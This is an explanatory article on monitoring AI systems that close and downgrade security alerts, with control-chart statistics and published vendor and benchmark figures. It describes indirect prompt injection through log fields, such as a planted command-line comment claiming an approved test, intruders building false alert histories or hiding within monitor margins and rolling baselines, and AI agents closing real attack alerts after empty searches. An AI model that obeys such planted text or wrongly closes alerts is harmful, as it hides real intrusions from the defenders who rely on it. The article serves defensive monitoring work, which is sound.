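# Monitoring automated alert decisions: how to detect unusual closures and downgrades by an AI system

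## How AI systems close and downgrade alerts

An alert is a detector's record that something may need attention, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a program running where programs do not normally run. In computer security, most detectors are rules that search the logs of an organisation's machines and accounts. The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that receives and investigates the alerts. Triage is the first decision on an alert, which is whether to close it, change its severity or escalate it to a person. Most alerts turn out to concern harmless activity. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that large operations receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction correspond to confirmed compromises.

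Vendors now sell systems in which a large language model makes this first decision. An automatic closure is an alert that the AI system closes without human review, and a downgrade is a decision to give an alert a lower severity than the detector assigned. Because nobody reads most of the alerts such a system closes, an organisation may want a monitor that checks its decisions and warns when someone is manipulating the system or when its behaviour has shifted. The simplest quantity to monitor is the closure rate, which is the number of automatic closures divided by the number of alerts received in the same period. The monitor compares this rate with a baseline, the record of past decisions that defines what is normal.

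Figures on how widely these systems are used come mainly from the companies that sell them. According to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, the security vendor SentinelOne claimed in August 2026 that its Purple AI product was handling more than 8,500 critical investigations a day without a person, and that over a third of eligible customers had it running. The daily figure counts investigations, not closures. ServiceNow's *Manage alerts autonomously agentic workflow* describes a similar function for IT operations, which closes alerts that the AI finds insignificant and is on by default.

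### From detector to closure

The best-documented case is Elastic, which makes software for storing and searching logs and runs its own SOC on it. In July 2026 Elastic published a step-by-step account of that SOC's pipeline. Suppose an employee's laptop runs a script from a temporary folder, and a detection rule produces an alert and passes it to a workflow, a fixed sequence of steps. The workflow first tries to close the alert without any AI. For alerts that carry a network address, for instance, it runs up to 16 stored queries to check whether the address belongs to the company, and one match is enough to close the alert.

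If no query resolves the alert about the script, the workflow gathers the information an analyst would want from more than 20 sources. This includes who owns the laptop and what their job is, where they have logged in from over the past seven days, which other alerts concerned the same person or machine in the last 72 hours, and how earlier cases with the same details ended. A language model receives all this and must begin its answer with a line in a set format, which gives a verdict of true positive (the activity is a threat) or false positive (it is not) and a confidence of high or low. A simple text match reads the line. If it finds a false positive with high confidence, the workflow attaches a note and closes the alert, typically within a minute of its creation. Any other answer opens a case. Specialised agents add their findings to the case, and a final agent gives a second verdict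 that can still close both the case and the alert.

The version that Elastic sells to customers uses a numerical threshold. The model returns a verdict of true positive, false positive or inconclusive, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The workflow closes false positives whose confidence falls in a range that the customer sets. The default range is 0.85 to 1, according to the product's documentation, *Alert analysis workflow*. The model generates the confidence number itself rather than calculating it from past results, so a verdict at 0.9 may not be right nine times in ten. Measuring how often it is right requires comparing verdicts with known outcomes. Elastic's own SOC broke down its agents' accuracy by confidence level when deciding to let them close 12% of cases alone, according to a summary on *Maggie Musquez*, an Elastic engineer's author page on the company's site.

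Elastic's published descriptions differ on whether automatic alert closure is on by default. *Journey to AlertZero*, an Elastic post about version 9.5, describes it as optional and disabled until the customer turns it on, while the documentation lists it as on by default. The two may describe different releases. In both accounts, nothing happens until someone attaches the workflow to a detection rule. Under the documented default, however, attaching it is enough to start automatic closures, so a team that expected only notes and tags would also have alerts closed. Anyone setting up a monitor should check this setting first.

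Downgrades are less well documented than closures. In August 2026 Elastic described a second set of agents in its SOC, one of which reads past cases for the same rule and recommends a severity of medium, high or critical, explaining any change. An alert downgraded from critical to medium stays open, so the closure rate doesn't reflect the downgrade. But the alert moves down the queue, where it may wait a long time if the SOC is busy.

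### What the decision log must hold

Monitoring can only use data that was recorded. Elastic's workflow records a note with the verdict, confidence and reasoning; a set of tags; a status with a close reason; and an execution history. These records are a good start, but they are written to help an analyst understand a single alert. Calculating statistics over thousands of alerts requires the same facts in separate fields for every alert, including those left open.

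| Field | Why a monitor needs it |
|---|---|
| Time of alert and time of decision | To count closures per hour or day |
| Detection rule | To tell a change in one kind of alert from a change in all |
| Original and final severity | To find downgrades, which leave the closure rate untouched |
| Verdict | To keep "false positive" apart from "inconclusive" |
| Confidence | To see whether decisions are moving towards or across the threshold |
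| Model and prompt version | To match a shift in decisions with an update |
| Who or what closed it | To separate fixed queries, the AI system and people |
| Searches run and records found | To pick out closures that rest on no evidence |

Recording who or what closed an alert is harder than it looks. AlertZero, a set of agents that Elastic put into technical preview in November 2026, has three levels of autonomy. At the lowest, an analyst approves each proposed action, and at the highest, the agents carry out selected actions and analysts review the results afterwards. Help Net Security's *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (2026) reports that actions approved by analysts run with the analysts' privileges and that the system records them as the analysts' decisions. Elastic's SOC also has a button in its chat channel, labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", that assigns the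 case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes and closes it. In both instances, the log shows a human decision even though the judgement may have been almost entirely the machine's. A log fit for monitoring would have separate fields for who proposed the closure and who approved it.

### Why a wrong closure is silent

If the agent escalates the script on the laptop and it turns out to be harmless, an analyst opens the case, finds nothing wrong and records a close reason that contradicts the AI's verdict. The mistake takes a few minutes of the analyst's time and leaves a record. But if the script is harmful and the agent closes the alert, nobody opens the case. The attacker carries on, and the log shows a false positive closed with high confidence, which looks exactly like a correct closure. The organisation may find out weeks later, when the damage surfaces, or not at all.

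The correct verdict is seldom available on the day an AI system closes an alert, so the nearest substitute is an analyst's opinion. Elastic reports that the correctness of its AI verdicts rose from 60% to 92% after it gave the agents more context, such as each rule's investigation guide and the outcomes of 30 days of past cases. The company calculated both figures by comparing the AI's verdict with the close reason the analyst picked, so they measure agreement, and only on cases that an analyst closed. This comparison can't check alerts that the system closes alone, because no analyst gives a reason for closing them. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence once analysts can accept the AI's verdict with one click, because their opinion is no longer independent of it.

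Elastic advises customers to track "true-positive escapes", real threats that the system closed, more closely than they track how much the queue shrinks. This is good advice but hard to follow, because an escape is by definition a threat the SOC missed.

### How often an unattacked system errs

Counting wrong closures requires alerts whose true labels are already known. Tsegai and colleagues built such a set, ALERT-BENCH, in October 2026. They replayed recorded activity from a four-day simulated attack on a company network through a working log-search system, so that detection rules fired as they would have at the time. They drew 1,247 alerts from the result, 225 of them caused by the attack. An AI system received one alert at a time, with no limits on how it searched the surrounding logs, and then closed or escalated the alert without access to the true label.

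The researchers tried five common ways of organising a language model's work, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. In the simplest, the model made a few searches and answered in one pass. In the second, it used each search result to guide the next search. The third ran three investigations of this kind and took the majority verdict. In the last two, the model reviewed its own answers, either through general self-criticism or by writing and answering checking questions.

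All five approaches closed a large share of the real attack alerts, even though nobody was trying to deceive the AI. The single-pass method closed the smallest share, 40.4%, and the approach with checking questions closed the largest, 70.2%. The approaches sent between 8.5% and 14.0% of all alerts to analysts, but 18% of alerts came from the attack, so each would have missed some attack alerts even if it had escalated no harmless ones.

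Many of the mistaken closures followed empty searches. When the method that used each result to choose the next search found no records at all, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing had happened. Four of the five approaches also found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, although closing an alert ends the investigation.

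On review, the method with checking questions changed 157 of its decisions, turning 79 escalations into closures and 78 closures into escalations. The total number of closures rose by only one, but the number of attack alerts the method caught fell by almost half, from 121 to 67. Monitoring only the closure rate would therefore have missed this drop.

The error rates do not transfer to a working SOC with a current model. The study used one scenario for the comparison, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web reconnaissance, in which an attacker probes a site for hidden pages or weak software. Such probing raises many alerts, and a SOC that misses half of them may still catch the intruder. Error rates also depend heavily on how the triage system is organised and which model it uses, and a buyer cannot infer them from the architecture or the model's size alone. The researchers'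 own design, AIDA, has a separate agent challenge each proposed decision and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same alerts and model, it missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. When five other models replaced GPT-4.1 on a subset of 300 alerts, AIDA's F1 score (a combined measure of attacks caught and escalations justified, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.098 to 0.952.

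### Drift and manipulation

Monitoring looks for changes in a system's decisions, so it does not detect errors made at a steady rate. These changes come from two sources that call for different responses. The first is drift, a change in inputs, model or environment that alters decisions without anyone intending harm. For example, a company may install a new mail program that triples its login alerts, or a vendor may replace one model with another. Elastic maintains the definition of its alert analysis workflow, which customers can read but not edit, so a revision could alter closures even if a customer has changed no settings. The workflow also gives the model the outcomes of similar past alerts. If the AI closed those alerts itself, one wrong closure can become part of the evidence for another.

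Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to make the system close or downgrade alerts it should escalate. It does not have to involve clever wording. Elastic's engineers want their agents to have a rule's track record, for example that 48 of its 50 alerts were false positives. An intruder could in principle build up such a record by setting off harmless alerts for weeks, though this is a conjecture from the design, not a reported attack.

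The more direct route is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants text in data a language model reads in order to steer its output. Logs contain a lot of text that outsiders wrote. An intruder who runs a command on a compromised machine controls its full text and can add a comment claiming that the command belongs to an approved test. The logging software copies the command line into the log, and a detection rule fires. In Elastic's recipe for customers who want to build a similar pipeline, the workflow then passes selected fields to the model, including the rule name, user, host and process command line. The model reads its instructions and the intruder's comment as one run of text, with no hard barrier between them. Web addresses, file names and email subject lines can also carry planted text. Such text can plainly reach the model, but how often it works is a separate question.

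Elastic closes what alerts it can with fixed queries, partly because language models have failure modes that fixed queries don't, including prompt injection. It also claims that one of its agents is safe from injected text because the agent has no tools and makes no outside queries, but this seems too strong. Without tools, the agent can't run a search for an attacker, but it still reads comments from past cases and details of the current event, and writes an analysis that the next agent uses to reach a verdict.

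### A worked example and three views

A hypothetical SOC receives 2,000 alerts a day. Its AI system closes 80% of them, or 1,600, and passes 400 to people. If each alert independently had an 80% chance of closure, the daily number of closures would have a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 18, and would fall between 1,564 and 1,636 on about 95% of days. A false alarm is a warning from the monitor when the quantity it measures has not changed. The team will tolerate one false alarm a year, which is one in 365 checks if the monitor runs once a day.

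The 80% is far above the 12% of cases that Elastic's SOC lets AI close, but those cases are the ones left after earlier steps have removed the easy alerts. The five approaches in ALERT-BENCH closed between 86.0% and 91.5%. The figure of 18 is probably too small for real traffic, because alerts arrive in clusters and software can close them in clusters too. Elastic's *Alert triage action steps* gives closing a whole batch of false positives as a typical use.

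Transaction alerts at a bank and clinical alerts in a hospital work the same way. The detector is tuned to miss little, the large majority of alerts are harmless, and the first decision on an alert can be to close it without further review. Here too, someone will review an alert that was wrongly escalated, but a wrongly closed one may be noticed only after a loss or an injury.

There are three views on how to guard such a system. The first is to monitor how often it closes alerts and which ones. The log already exists, counting takes almost no effort, and a system that has drifted or that someone has subverted should eventually close more alerts than it used to, or different ones. The second is to have someone independent re-examine a random sample of closed alerts. This takes analysts' time, but its supporters argue that a rate doesn't show whether any closure was right, as the 79 and 78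 reversed decisions in ALERT-BENCH illustrate. The third is to limit in advance what the AI may close, so that some alerts reach a person regardless of the model's output. Its supporters consider this safer because the other two methods find a bad closure only after the system has made it.

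## The case for watching the closure rate

Supporters of monitoring the closure rate point out that a team can calculate it without knowing which decisions were correct. It also covers every decision, not just a re-checked sample, and is available the same evening. Suppose an update makes the model close alerts too readily, and it closes 1,800 of the day's 2,000 alerts instead of the usual 1,600. The team can see that something has changed without knowing which of the 200 extra closures were wrong.

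AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, takes this view in its current guidance for companies that run AI agents, *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*. It recommends collecting two to four weeks of measurements for each agent, including escalation rates and confidence scores, as a baseline. In alert triage, the escalation rate gives the closure rate, because a system that closes 80% of alerts passes the other 20% to people. AWS argues that fixed thresholds, such as a warning whenever the rate passes 90%, catch obvious breakages but miss gradual shifts. It also considers response times and error counts insufficient, since an agent can respond quickly and without errors while its decisions get worse.

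AWS offers no measurements of how well this works, and it sells the anomaly-detection product it recommends. Other evidence is thin too. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented an approach or a tool. It found no formal evaluation in 45 of those 78, and only nine tested monitoring in live use. For generative AI, the evidence was mostly vendor claims and other unreviewed material. The case for watching the closure rate therefore rests mostly on the well-understood mathematics of control charts and on the assumption, which the mathematics cannot prove, that drift or manipulation will change the rate at all.

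### Charting the rate as well as the count

A rise in closures may only reflect a rise in alerts. Suppose an AI system normally closes 80% of 2,000 daily alerts, and a noisy detection rule adds 500 more. If the system still closes 80%, closures jump from 1,600 to 2,000, which is 22 standard deviations above normal, even though the system is behaving as before. The closure rate can also rise while the count stays the same. If a broken connection cuts the day's alerts to 1,800 and the system still closes 1,600, the rate has climbed to 89%.

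The rate can also mislead. If all 500 extra alerts are plainly harmless and the system closes every one, the rate rises to 84% (2,100 of 2,500), even though the system handles each kind of alert as it did the day before. A team that plots alerts, closures and the closure rate side by side can usually tell these cases apart, and the detection-rule field in the log shows where the extra alerts came from. A separate rate for each rule would make this easier, but every added chart also adds false alarms.

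### A Shewhart chart for the closure rate

A control chart plots a statistic over time, with limits that trigger a warning when the statistic crosses them. The American physicist Walter Shewhart devised it in the 1920s, while working on the quality of telephone equipment, to separate ordinary variation from variation that had a cause worth finding. The version for proportions, the p-chart, needs only the baseline rate p and the number of alerts n received that day. University of Minnesota Morris' *7.4.1 P Chart* gives its limits as:

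upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

lower limit = p − 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the binomial formula for the standard deviation of the day's rate. For the example SOC it comes to 0.89 percentage points, or about 18 closures out of 2,000 alerts, as given earlier. Three standard deviations are about 54 closures, so the limits are 77.3% and 82.7%. The monitor warns if the system closes at least 1,654 of the 2,000 alerts, or at most 1,546. On a quiet Sunday with 500 alerts, the limits widen to 74.6% and 85.4%, because chance affects the rate more when there are fewer alerts.

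The usual measure of a chart's performance is its average run length, the average number of checks until it gives a warning. When nothing has changed, this is the average interval between false alarms. After a change, it is the average delay from the start of the change to the warning. For a Shewhart chart, it is one divided by the probability of crossing a limit on a given day. An unchanged, normally distributed count has a 0.27% chance of being more than three standard deviations from its average, which gives one false alarm every 370 days, just within the example's tolerance of one a year.

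Now suppose the system starts closing 18 more alerts every day. The daily average rises to 1,618, which puts the upper limit two standard deviations above it instead of three. The chance of a warning rises to about 2.3% a day, for an average delay of 44 days. The delay is so long because the chart tests each day separately. Forty slightly high days in a row are very unlikely to be chance, but the chart gives no warning if none of them crosses the limit. In about one case in ten, the first warning would take more than 100 days.

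### Charts that combine several days

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart addresses this by plotting an average in which recent days count most. Roberts introduced it in 1959, according to Montana State University's *9.7 Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. Each day's value combines the new count with the previous value:

new average = λ × today's closures + (1 − λ) × previous average

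The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The first day's calculation uses the baseline of 1,600 as the previous average. With λ = 0.2, today's count has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16%, and the count from the day before that 12.8%. High and low days partly cancel, so the average varies much less than the daily counts. Its standard deviation settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)) times the daily one, which for λ = 0.2 is a third, or about 6 closures, so the limits can be much closer to the baseline. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook on quality control, sets them 2.938 of these smaller standard deviations from the baseline. Here, that gives a warning when the average rises above about 1,617.6 or falls below about 1,582.4.

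Researchers already use such charts on machine-learning models. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) applies moving averages with only an upper limit to detect drift as new data arrives. Unlike a chart of closures, this method needs correct answers for the cases it samples, because it tracks the model's prediction errors.

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed another solution in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It keeps a running total of small deviations and warns when the total passes a threshold. A one-sided CUSUM for increases works as follows:

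new total = the larger of 0 and (previous total + today's closures − baseline − allowance)

The allowance is the part of each day's excess that is left out of the total, so that ordinary variation does not accumulate. The total never goes below zero. Otherwise, a month of slightly low counts would push it far below zero and delay the detection of a later rise. The University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommends an allowance of half the change that the team wants to detect. For a rise of one standard deviation, or 18 closures, the allowance is 9 closures. A common threshold is 5 standard deviations, or 90 closures. Each day the SOC subtracts 1,609 from the number of closures, adds the result to the total, and investigates if the total exceeds 90.

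The table shows nine invented days on which the system closes about 18 more alerts than before. The number of alerts stays at 2,000.

| Day | Closures | Moving average (limit 1,617.6) | CUSUM (threshold 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,625 | 1,605.0 | 16 |
| 2 | 1,598 | 1,603.6 | 5 |
| 3 | 1,631 | 1,609.1 | 27 |
| 4 | 1,612 | 1,609.7 | 30 |
| 5 | 1,640 | 1,615.7 | 61 |
| 6 | 1,603 | 1,613.2 | 55 |
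| 7 | 1,622 | 1,614.9 | 68 |
| 8 | 1,609 | 1,613.8 | 68 |
| 9 | 1,634 | 1,617.8 | 93 |

No day's count comes near the Shewhart chart's limit of 1,654, but the moving average and the CUSUM both give a warning on day 9. The day on which the CUSUM's total last rose above zero is also a rough estimate of when the change began, which the team can compare with the dates of software updates. The textbook chapter estimates the new level by adding the allowance to the baseline, then adding the total divided by the number of days since it left zero. Here that gives 1,600 + 9 + 93/9, or about 1,619 closures a day.

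When the number of alerts varies, the team should replace the daily count with a standardised rate, which is the day's closure rate minus the baseline rate, divided by the standard deviation for that day's number of alerts. The allowance is then 0.5 and the threshold 5, however many alerts arrive. CUSUM charts are an established method, and the international standard on them covers data with two classes, such as closed and not closed, according to the contents listed in iTeh Standards' *Control charts*.

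### How quickly each chart gives a warning

The textbook chapter calculates average run lengths for all three charts, assuming daily counts are independent and normally distributed. The table below converts its figures into closures and days. Every chart checks for both rises and falls, so the CUSUM column is for a pair of totals, one for rises and one for falls.

| Lasting change in daily closures | Shewhart | Moving average | CUSUM |
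|---|---|---|---|
| None (days between false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 9 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 18 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 36 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 54 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a lasting rise of 18 closures a day about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The statistics company SAS publishes tables, calculated by a different method, that give the same delay for the CUSUM (10.38 days) and the same interval between false alarms (465 days). A single CUSUM that detects only rises has the same delay and gives a false alarm about every 931 days.

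The charts have different false-alarm intervals, which puts the Shewhart chart at a slight disadvantage in this comparison. A team that watches only for rises and accepts one false alarm a year could lower the Shewhart limit to about 2.8 standard deviations and the CUSUM threshold to about 4.1. The average delays would then be about 26 days for the Shewhart chart and 8.5 days for the CUSUM, a smaller gap, but the CUSUM would still be three times as fast.

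The moving average and the CUSUM perform almost equally well. According to the University of the Aegean slides, the CUSUM has the shortest delay of any chart with the same false-alarm interval, but in the textbook's unrounded figures the moving average's delay is 0.02 days shorter. The CUSUM's optimality applies to the worst case, in which the change starts when the running total is at its least favourable value. A SOC can reasonably pick whichever chart its staff find easier to read.

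These figures also mean that a same-day warning can be expected only for a large surge. If closures jump by 80 a day or more, a Shewhart chart gives a warning on the first day more than nine times in ten, but no chart of daily totals comes close to that rate for a rise of 18. The textbook suggests running a Shewhart chart alongside a CUSUM to cover both sudden and gradual changes, though together they produce more false alarms than either does alone.

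Checking every hour instead of every day helps mainly when the system begins closing almost every alert, because smaller changes need a longer record to detect. The example SOC receives about 83 alerts an hour and closes about 67 of them. An hourly Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations would give a false alarm every 370 hours, or about every 15 days. Reducing false alarms to one a year would require limits at nearly 3.9 standard deviations, and the chart would then give no warning until the system closed about 81 of the 83 alerts.

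### Why real counts vary more than the formula allows

The standard deviation of 18 assumes that decisions are independent and that the probability of closure is the same every day. Clusters of related alerts violate the first assumption. If alerts came in groups of nine and each group shared one decision, the standard deviation would be three times as large, because there would be only one-ninth as many independent decisions.

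The probability of closure also changes from day to day. Detection engineers add and retire rules, software updates trigger waves of harmless alerts, and weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic. If the underlying closure rate varied with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, the daily count would again vary about three times as much as the binomial formula predicts. The gap widens as the number of alerts grows. At 20,000 alerts a day, the formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.28 points, but the underlying rate would still vary by 2.5 points, so the limits would be about nine times too narrow.

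Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion, and health services have often run into it. Mohammed and Laney, in *Overdispersion in health care performance data* (2006), describe how very large samples pull the limits so close together that too many points seem to need explaining. *Chapter 14 Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives raw data on the share of emergency patients that English hospitals saw within four hours, over 20 weeks with more than 265,000 attendances each. The average is 95.3%, and the binomial formula puts the limits at about 95.2% and 95.4%. Sixteen of the 20 weeks fall outside them. An SOC would soon stop reading a chart that raised alarms that often.

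### Removing the weekly pattern

The team should remove the predictable part of the extra variation before widening any limits. Suppose the example system closes 78% of alerts on weekdays and 85% at weekends, which averages 80% if the number of alerts is the same every day. With a single baseline of 80% and an upper limit of 82.7%, the chart would give a false alarm on nearly every Saturday and Sunday. It would also miss a Wednesday rate of 82%, which is more than four standard deviations above the weekday average.

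Separate baselines for weekdays and weekends solve both problems. The weekday limits become about 75.2% and 80.8%, and the weekend limits 82.6% and 87.4%, so the Wednesday with an 82% closure rate now triggers a warning. If each day of the week has its own pattern, a team can compare Mondays with Mondays. Public holidays and monthly software updates may also need their own baselines. The team can subtract the day's expected rate from the observed rate and apply a moving average or CUSUM to the difference, as before.

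A separate baseline for each day of the week requires more history than AWS recommends. Two to four weeks of data contain only two to four Mondays, too few to establish what a normal Monday looks like. Using one baseline for weekdays and another for weekends makes better use of a short record.

### Widening the limits to match the data

The statistician David Laney proposed a correction for the variation that remains. His starting point is a maxim he credits to Donald Wheeler, another statistician: "Why assume the variation when you can measure it?" The method, as Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, describes it, takes four steps:

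1. For each day in the baseline, subtract the average closure rate from that day's rate and divide by the binomial standard deviation for the number of alerts received.
2. Take the absolute difference between each day's result and the previous day's.
3. Average these differences and divide by 1.128, which is the average difference that two independent values with a standard deviation of 1 would show.
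4. Multiply the distance between the centre line and each limit by the result.

If the binomial formula is right, the factor is close to 1 and the limits barely move. An average difference of about 3.4 gives a factor of 3. In the emergency-department data the factor is about 10.6, which moves the limits to roughly 94.0% and 96.6% and puts all 20 weeks inside them. *Chapter 14 Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* reports that Laney recommends his chart as a general default, since little is lost when there is no extra variation.

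The advantage of using differences between neighbouring days is that they hardly change if the rate drifts slowly upwards during the baseline period. The ordinary standard deviation of the whole baseline would include that drift and widen the limits. But when busy or quiet spells last for several days, neighbouring days resemble each other, so the differences are small and the limits come out too narrow.

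Other methods deal with this more directly. Mohammed and Laney report that the statistician David Spiegelhalter favoured a random-effects model, which allows the underlying rate to vary. In *Stein EWMA Control Charts for Count Processes*, Weiß (2024) builds moving-average charts for counts that depend on earlier counts, and designs them to detect changes in variation as well. That can matter for triage, because a system that closes far too many alerts on some days and far too few on others may still have a normal average. For an SOC starting out, Laney's correction on top of a weekday and weekend baseline is probably enough, provided someone checks how often the chart would have given a warning in past months when nothing was wrong.

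### If the true deviation is three times larger

Suppose the example SOC measures its daily variation and finds a standard deviation of 54 closures instead of 18. If it kept the original limits, the Shewhart chart would give a false alarm about every three days, and a CUSUM that detects only rises would give one about every 11 days. To restore the intended false-alarm intervals, the SOC would have to widen every limit threefold.

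| | Deviation of 18 | Deviation of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart limits, closures a day | 1,546 to 1,654 | 1,439 to 1,761 |
| Shewhart limits, closure rate | 77.3% to 82.7% | 72% to 88% |
| CUSUM allowance and threshold, closures | 9 and 90 | 27 and 270 |
| Average delay for a rise of 18, Shewhart | 44 days | 235 days |
| Average delay for a rise of 18, CUSUM | 10 days | 86 days |

A lasting rise of 18 closures a day is now only a third of a standard deviation, and the CUSUM needs nearly three months to detect it. On the original assumption, it needed 10 days. The rise would now have to be 54 closures a day to be detected that quickly. The team can shorten the delay by tuning the CUSUM to smaller changes. With an allowance of 0.25 standard deviations and a threshold of 8, it detects a rise of 18 in about 54 days on average, and false alarms come about every 737 days. The measured variation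 affects how much an intruder could do within these margins more than the choice of chart does.

Removing predictable variation is worth the effort because it makes the chart more sensitive without increasing false alarms. If separate weekday and weekend baselines cut the standard deviation from 54 to 36, every limit moves a third closer to the baseline. Widening the limits reduces false alarms but makes the chart less sensitive.

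### Setting and updating the baseline

All the run lengths above hold only if the team knows the true average and standard deviation. In practice, it has to estimate both from past data. With 28 days of history, an error of 10% or more in the standard deviation is common. If the estimate is 10% too low, the Shewhart chart gives a false alarm every 144 days on average instead of every 370.

The CUSUM is more sensitive to an error in the average, because it adds up the same small error every day. If the true average is a quarter of a standard deviation above the estimate, which is 4 or 5 closures in the example, the interval between false alarms falls from 931 days to 142, by SAS's figures. Two weeks of data can easily produce an error of that size. One remedy is to set wider limits until the record is longer. In the textbook chapter's example with 100 baseline observations, the moving-average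 chart's limits have to be about 15% wider to give a 90% chance of achieving the intended false-alarm interval, and a two-week baseline would need even wider limits.

Baselines also go out of date. AWS warns that one frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous", and recommends weekly rolling updates for agents that are still changing and monthly or less frequent updates for stable ones. This is sensible for harmless change, but a rolling baseline also absorbs harmful change. If closures rise by 18 a day and the team recalculates the baseline each week from the previous four weeks, the baseline goes up by 4 or 5 closures after one week and by the full 18 after four. A CUSUM that would otherwise take 10 days on average to detect the rise may never reach its threshold. The team can guard against this by keeping a second chart with a fixed baseline and replacing that baseline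 only after someone has explained why the rate changed.

The CUSUM is worth restarting after a planned change, such as a new model from the vendor or a rewritten detection rule, because the old baseline no longer describes the system. AWS advises plotting such changes alongside the measurements. Faults are also most likely in the days after a restart. For this situation, the textbook chapter describes a "headstart", in which the CUSUM begins at half its threshold instead of at zero. In the standard example, this cuts the average delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation from 10.4 days to 6.4, while the interval between false alarms falls only from 465 days to 430.

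Many detection rules produce only a few alerts a day, too few for the normal approximation to hold, so charts for individual rules need more care. For a rule with an average of two closures a day, the textbook chapter shows that a standard Shewhart chart for counts gives a false alarm about every 60 days and can never detect a fall, because its lower limit is zero. With an average of four closures a day, a CUSUM designed for counts detects a rise to six in about 10 days, compared with 23 for the Shewhart chart, and gives fewer false alarms. Teams can also group rules that produce few alerts, though a change in one rule then has less effect on the total.

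### Why a falling rate deserves a warning

The main worry is an AI system that closes too much, but a fall in the closure rate also matters because it gives analysts more work. If the example system's rate slips from 80% to 75%, the number of alerts that reach people rises from 400 a day to 500, a quarter more. Analysts who fall behind may rush their decisions or leave alerts waiting, and a real threat can sit in the queue for hours. Dropping the lower limit would halve the number of false alarms, but the monitor would no longer detect these falls. AWS gives a slowly rising escalation rate as its first example of a shift that fixed thresholds miss.

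The causes of a fall in the closure rate are also worth knowing. The system may have lost access to a source of evidence and be escalating alerts that it could normally resolve. A new model version may be more cautious. A real attack may be under way, in which case the system is working correctly and the fall is a second reason to look at the escalated alerts. An intruder could also set off hundreds of alerts that the system is bound to escalate, to hide the one that matters, though this is conjecture, not a reported case.

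Watching for a fall requires a second CUSUM that mirrors the one for rises:

new total = the larger of 0 and (previous total + baseline − allowance − today's closures)

To detect falls in the example, the SOC subtracts each day's closures from 1,591 and adds the result to a second total. The delays are the same as for rises. Running both totals shortens the interval between false alarms from 931 days to 465, which is still longer than a year.

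The lower total can also reveal a rise that the monitor missed. Suppose an intruder's planted text causes 18 extra closures a day, and a rolling baseline adjusts to them before the upper total reaches its threshold. When the intruder leaves, closures fall from 1,618 a day to 1,600, which is one standard deviation below the new baseline. Unless the baseline adjusts to this fall too, the lower total will trigger a warning about 10 days later, giving the team a reason to review the closures of the preceding weeks.

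## Finding patterns in downgraded alerts

The closure rate doesn't reflect downgrades, and even a chart of total downgrades can miss a change in them. A single detection rule, machine or customer usually accounts for a tiny share of alerts, so the system could downgrade every alert from one of them while the total stays within its normal range. To find such a change, the team has to look at which alerts the system downgrades and by how much.

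### The severity transition table

A severity transition table counts alerts by original severity in the rows and final severity in the columns. In the example SOC, 2,800 alerts a week stay open for people to handle, and the AI system sets a severity for each. Each cell in the table below shows the baseline count followed by this week's count, both invented.

| Original severity | Final high | Final medium | Final low | Total |
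|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 340 → 318 | 50 → 50 | 10 → 32 | 400 |
| Medium | 60 → 60 | 1,000 → 1,022 | 140 → 118 | 1,200 |
| Low | 10 → 10 | 90 → 90 | 1,100 → 1,100 | 1,200 |

The three cells at the top right count the downgrades, which total 200 in both weeks. But the number of alerts that dropped from high to low has more than tripled, while fewer dropped from medium to low.

A chi-square test measures how unlikely such a difference is if nothing has changed. If the row totals differ between weeks, the team first scales each baseline row to this week's total. For each cell, it then subtracts the baseline count from this week's count, squares the result and divides by the baseline count. The sum over all nine cells is 53.8, of which 48.4 comes from the high-to-low cell. The threshold for a weekly check with one false alarm a year is about 15.1, so this sum is a clear warning.

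That calculation assumes the baseline is long enough for its random variation to be negligible. If the team compared this week with a single earlier week, it would have to account for random variation in both weeks, and the same counts would give 14.4, just below the threshold.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of the change instead of how surprising it is:

divergence = sum over all cells of p × ln(p/q)

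Here p is the cell's share of this week's alerts and q is its share in the baseline. The result is zero when the two tables have the same shares. It is 0.0064 for the whole table, 0.040 for the high row alone and 0.0017 for the medium row, so the high row changed more than the medium row. With ten times as many alerts in the same proportions, chi-square would be ten times larger, but the divergence would stay the same. A busy SOC can therefore use the divergence to ignore changes that are statistically significant but too small to matter. The formula fails if a cell that now contains alerts had none in the baseline. A common fix is to add half an alert to every cell.

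Clusters of related alerts inflate chi-square just as they inflate the variation in daily closures. The safest way to set a threshold is to calculate the statistic for many past weeks in which nothing was wrong. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a design for language models that make decisions, uses a chi-square test to compare the model's last 50 decisions with their usual frequencies. It sets its thresholds by simulation so that at most 5% of unchanged streams raise a false alarm.

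### Breaking the decisions down by group

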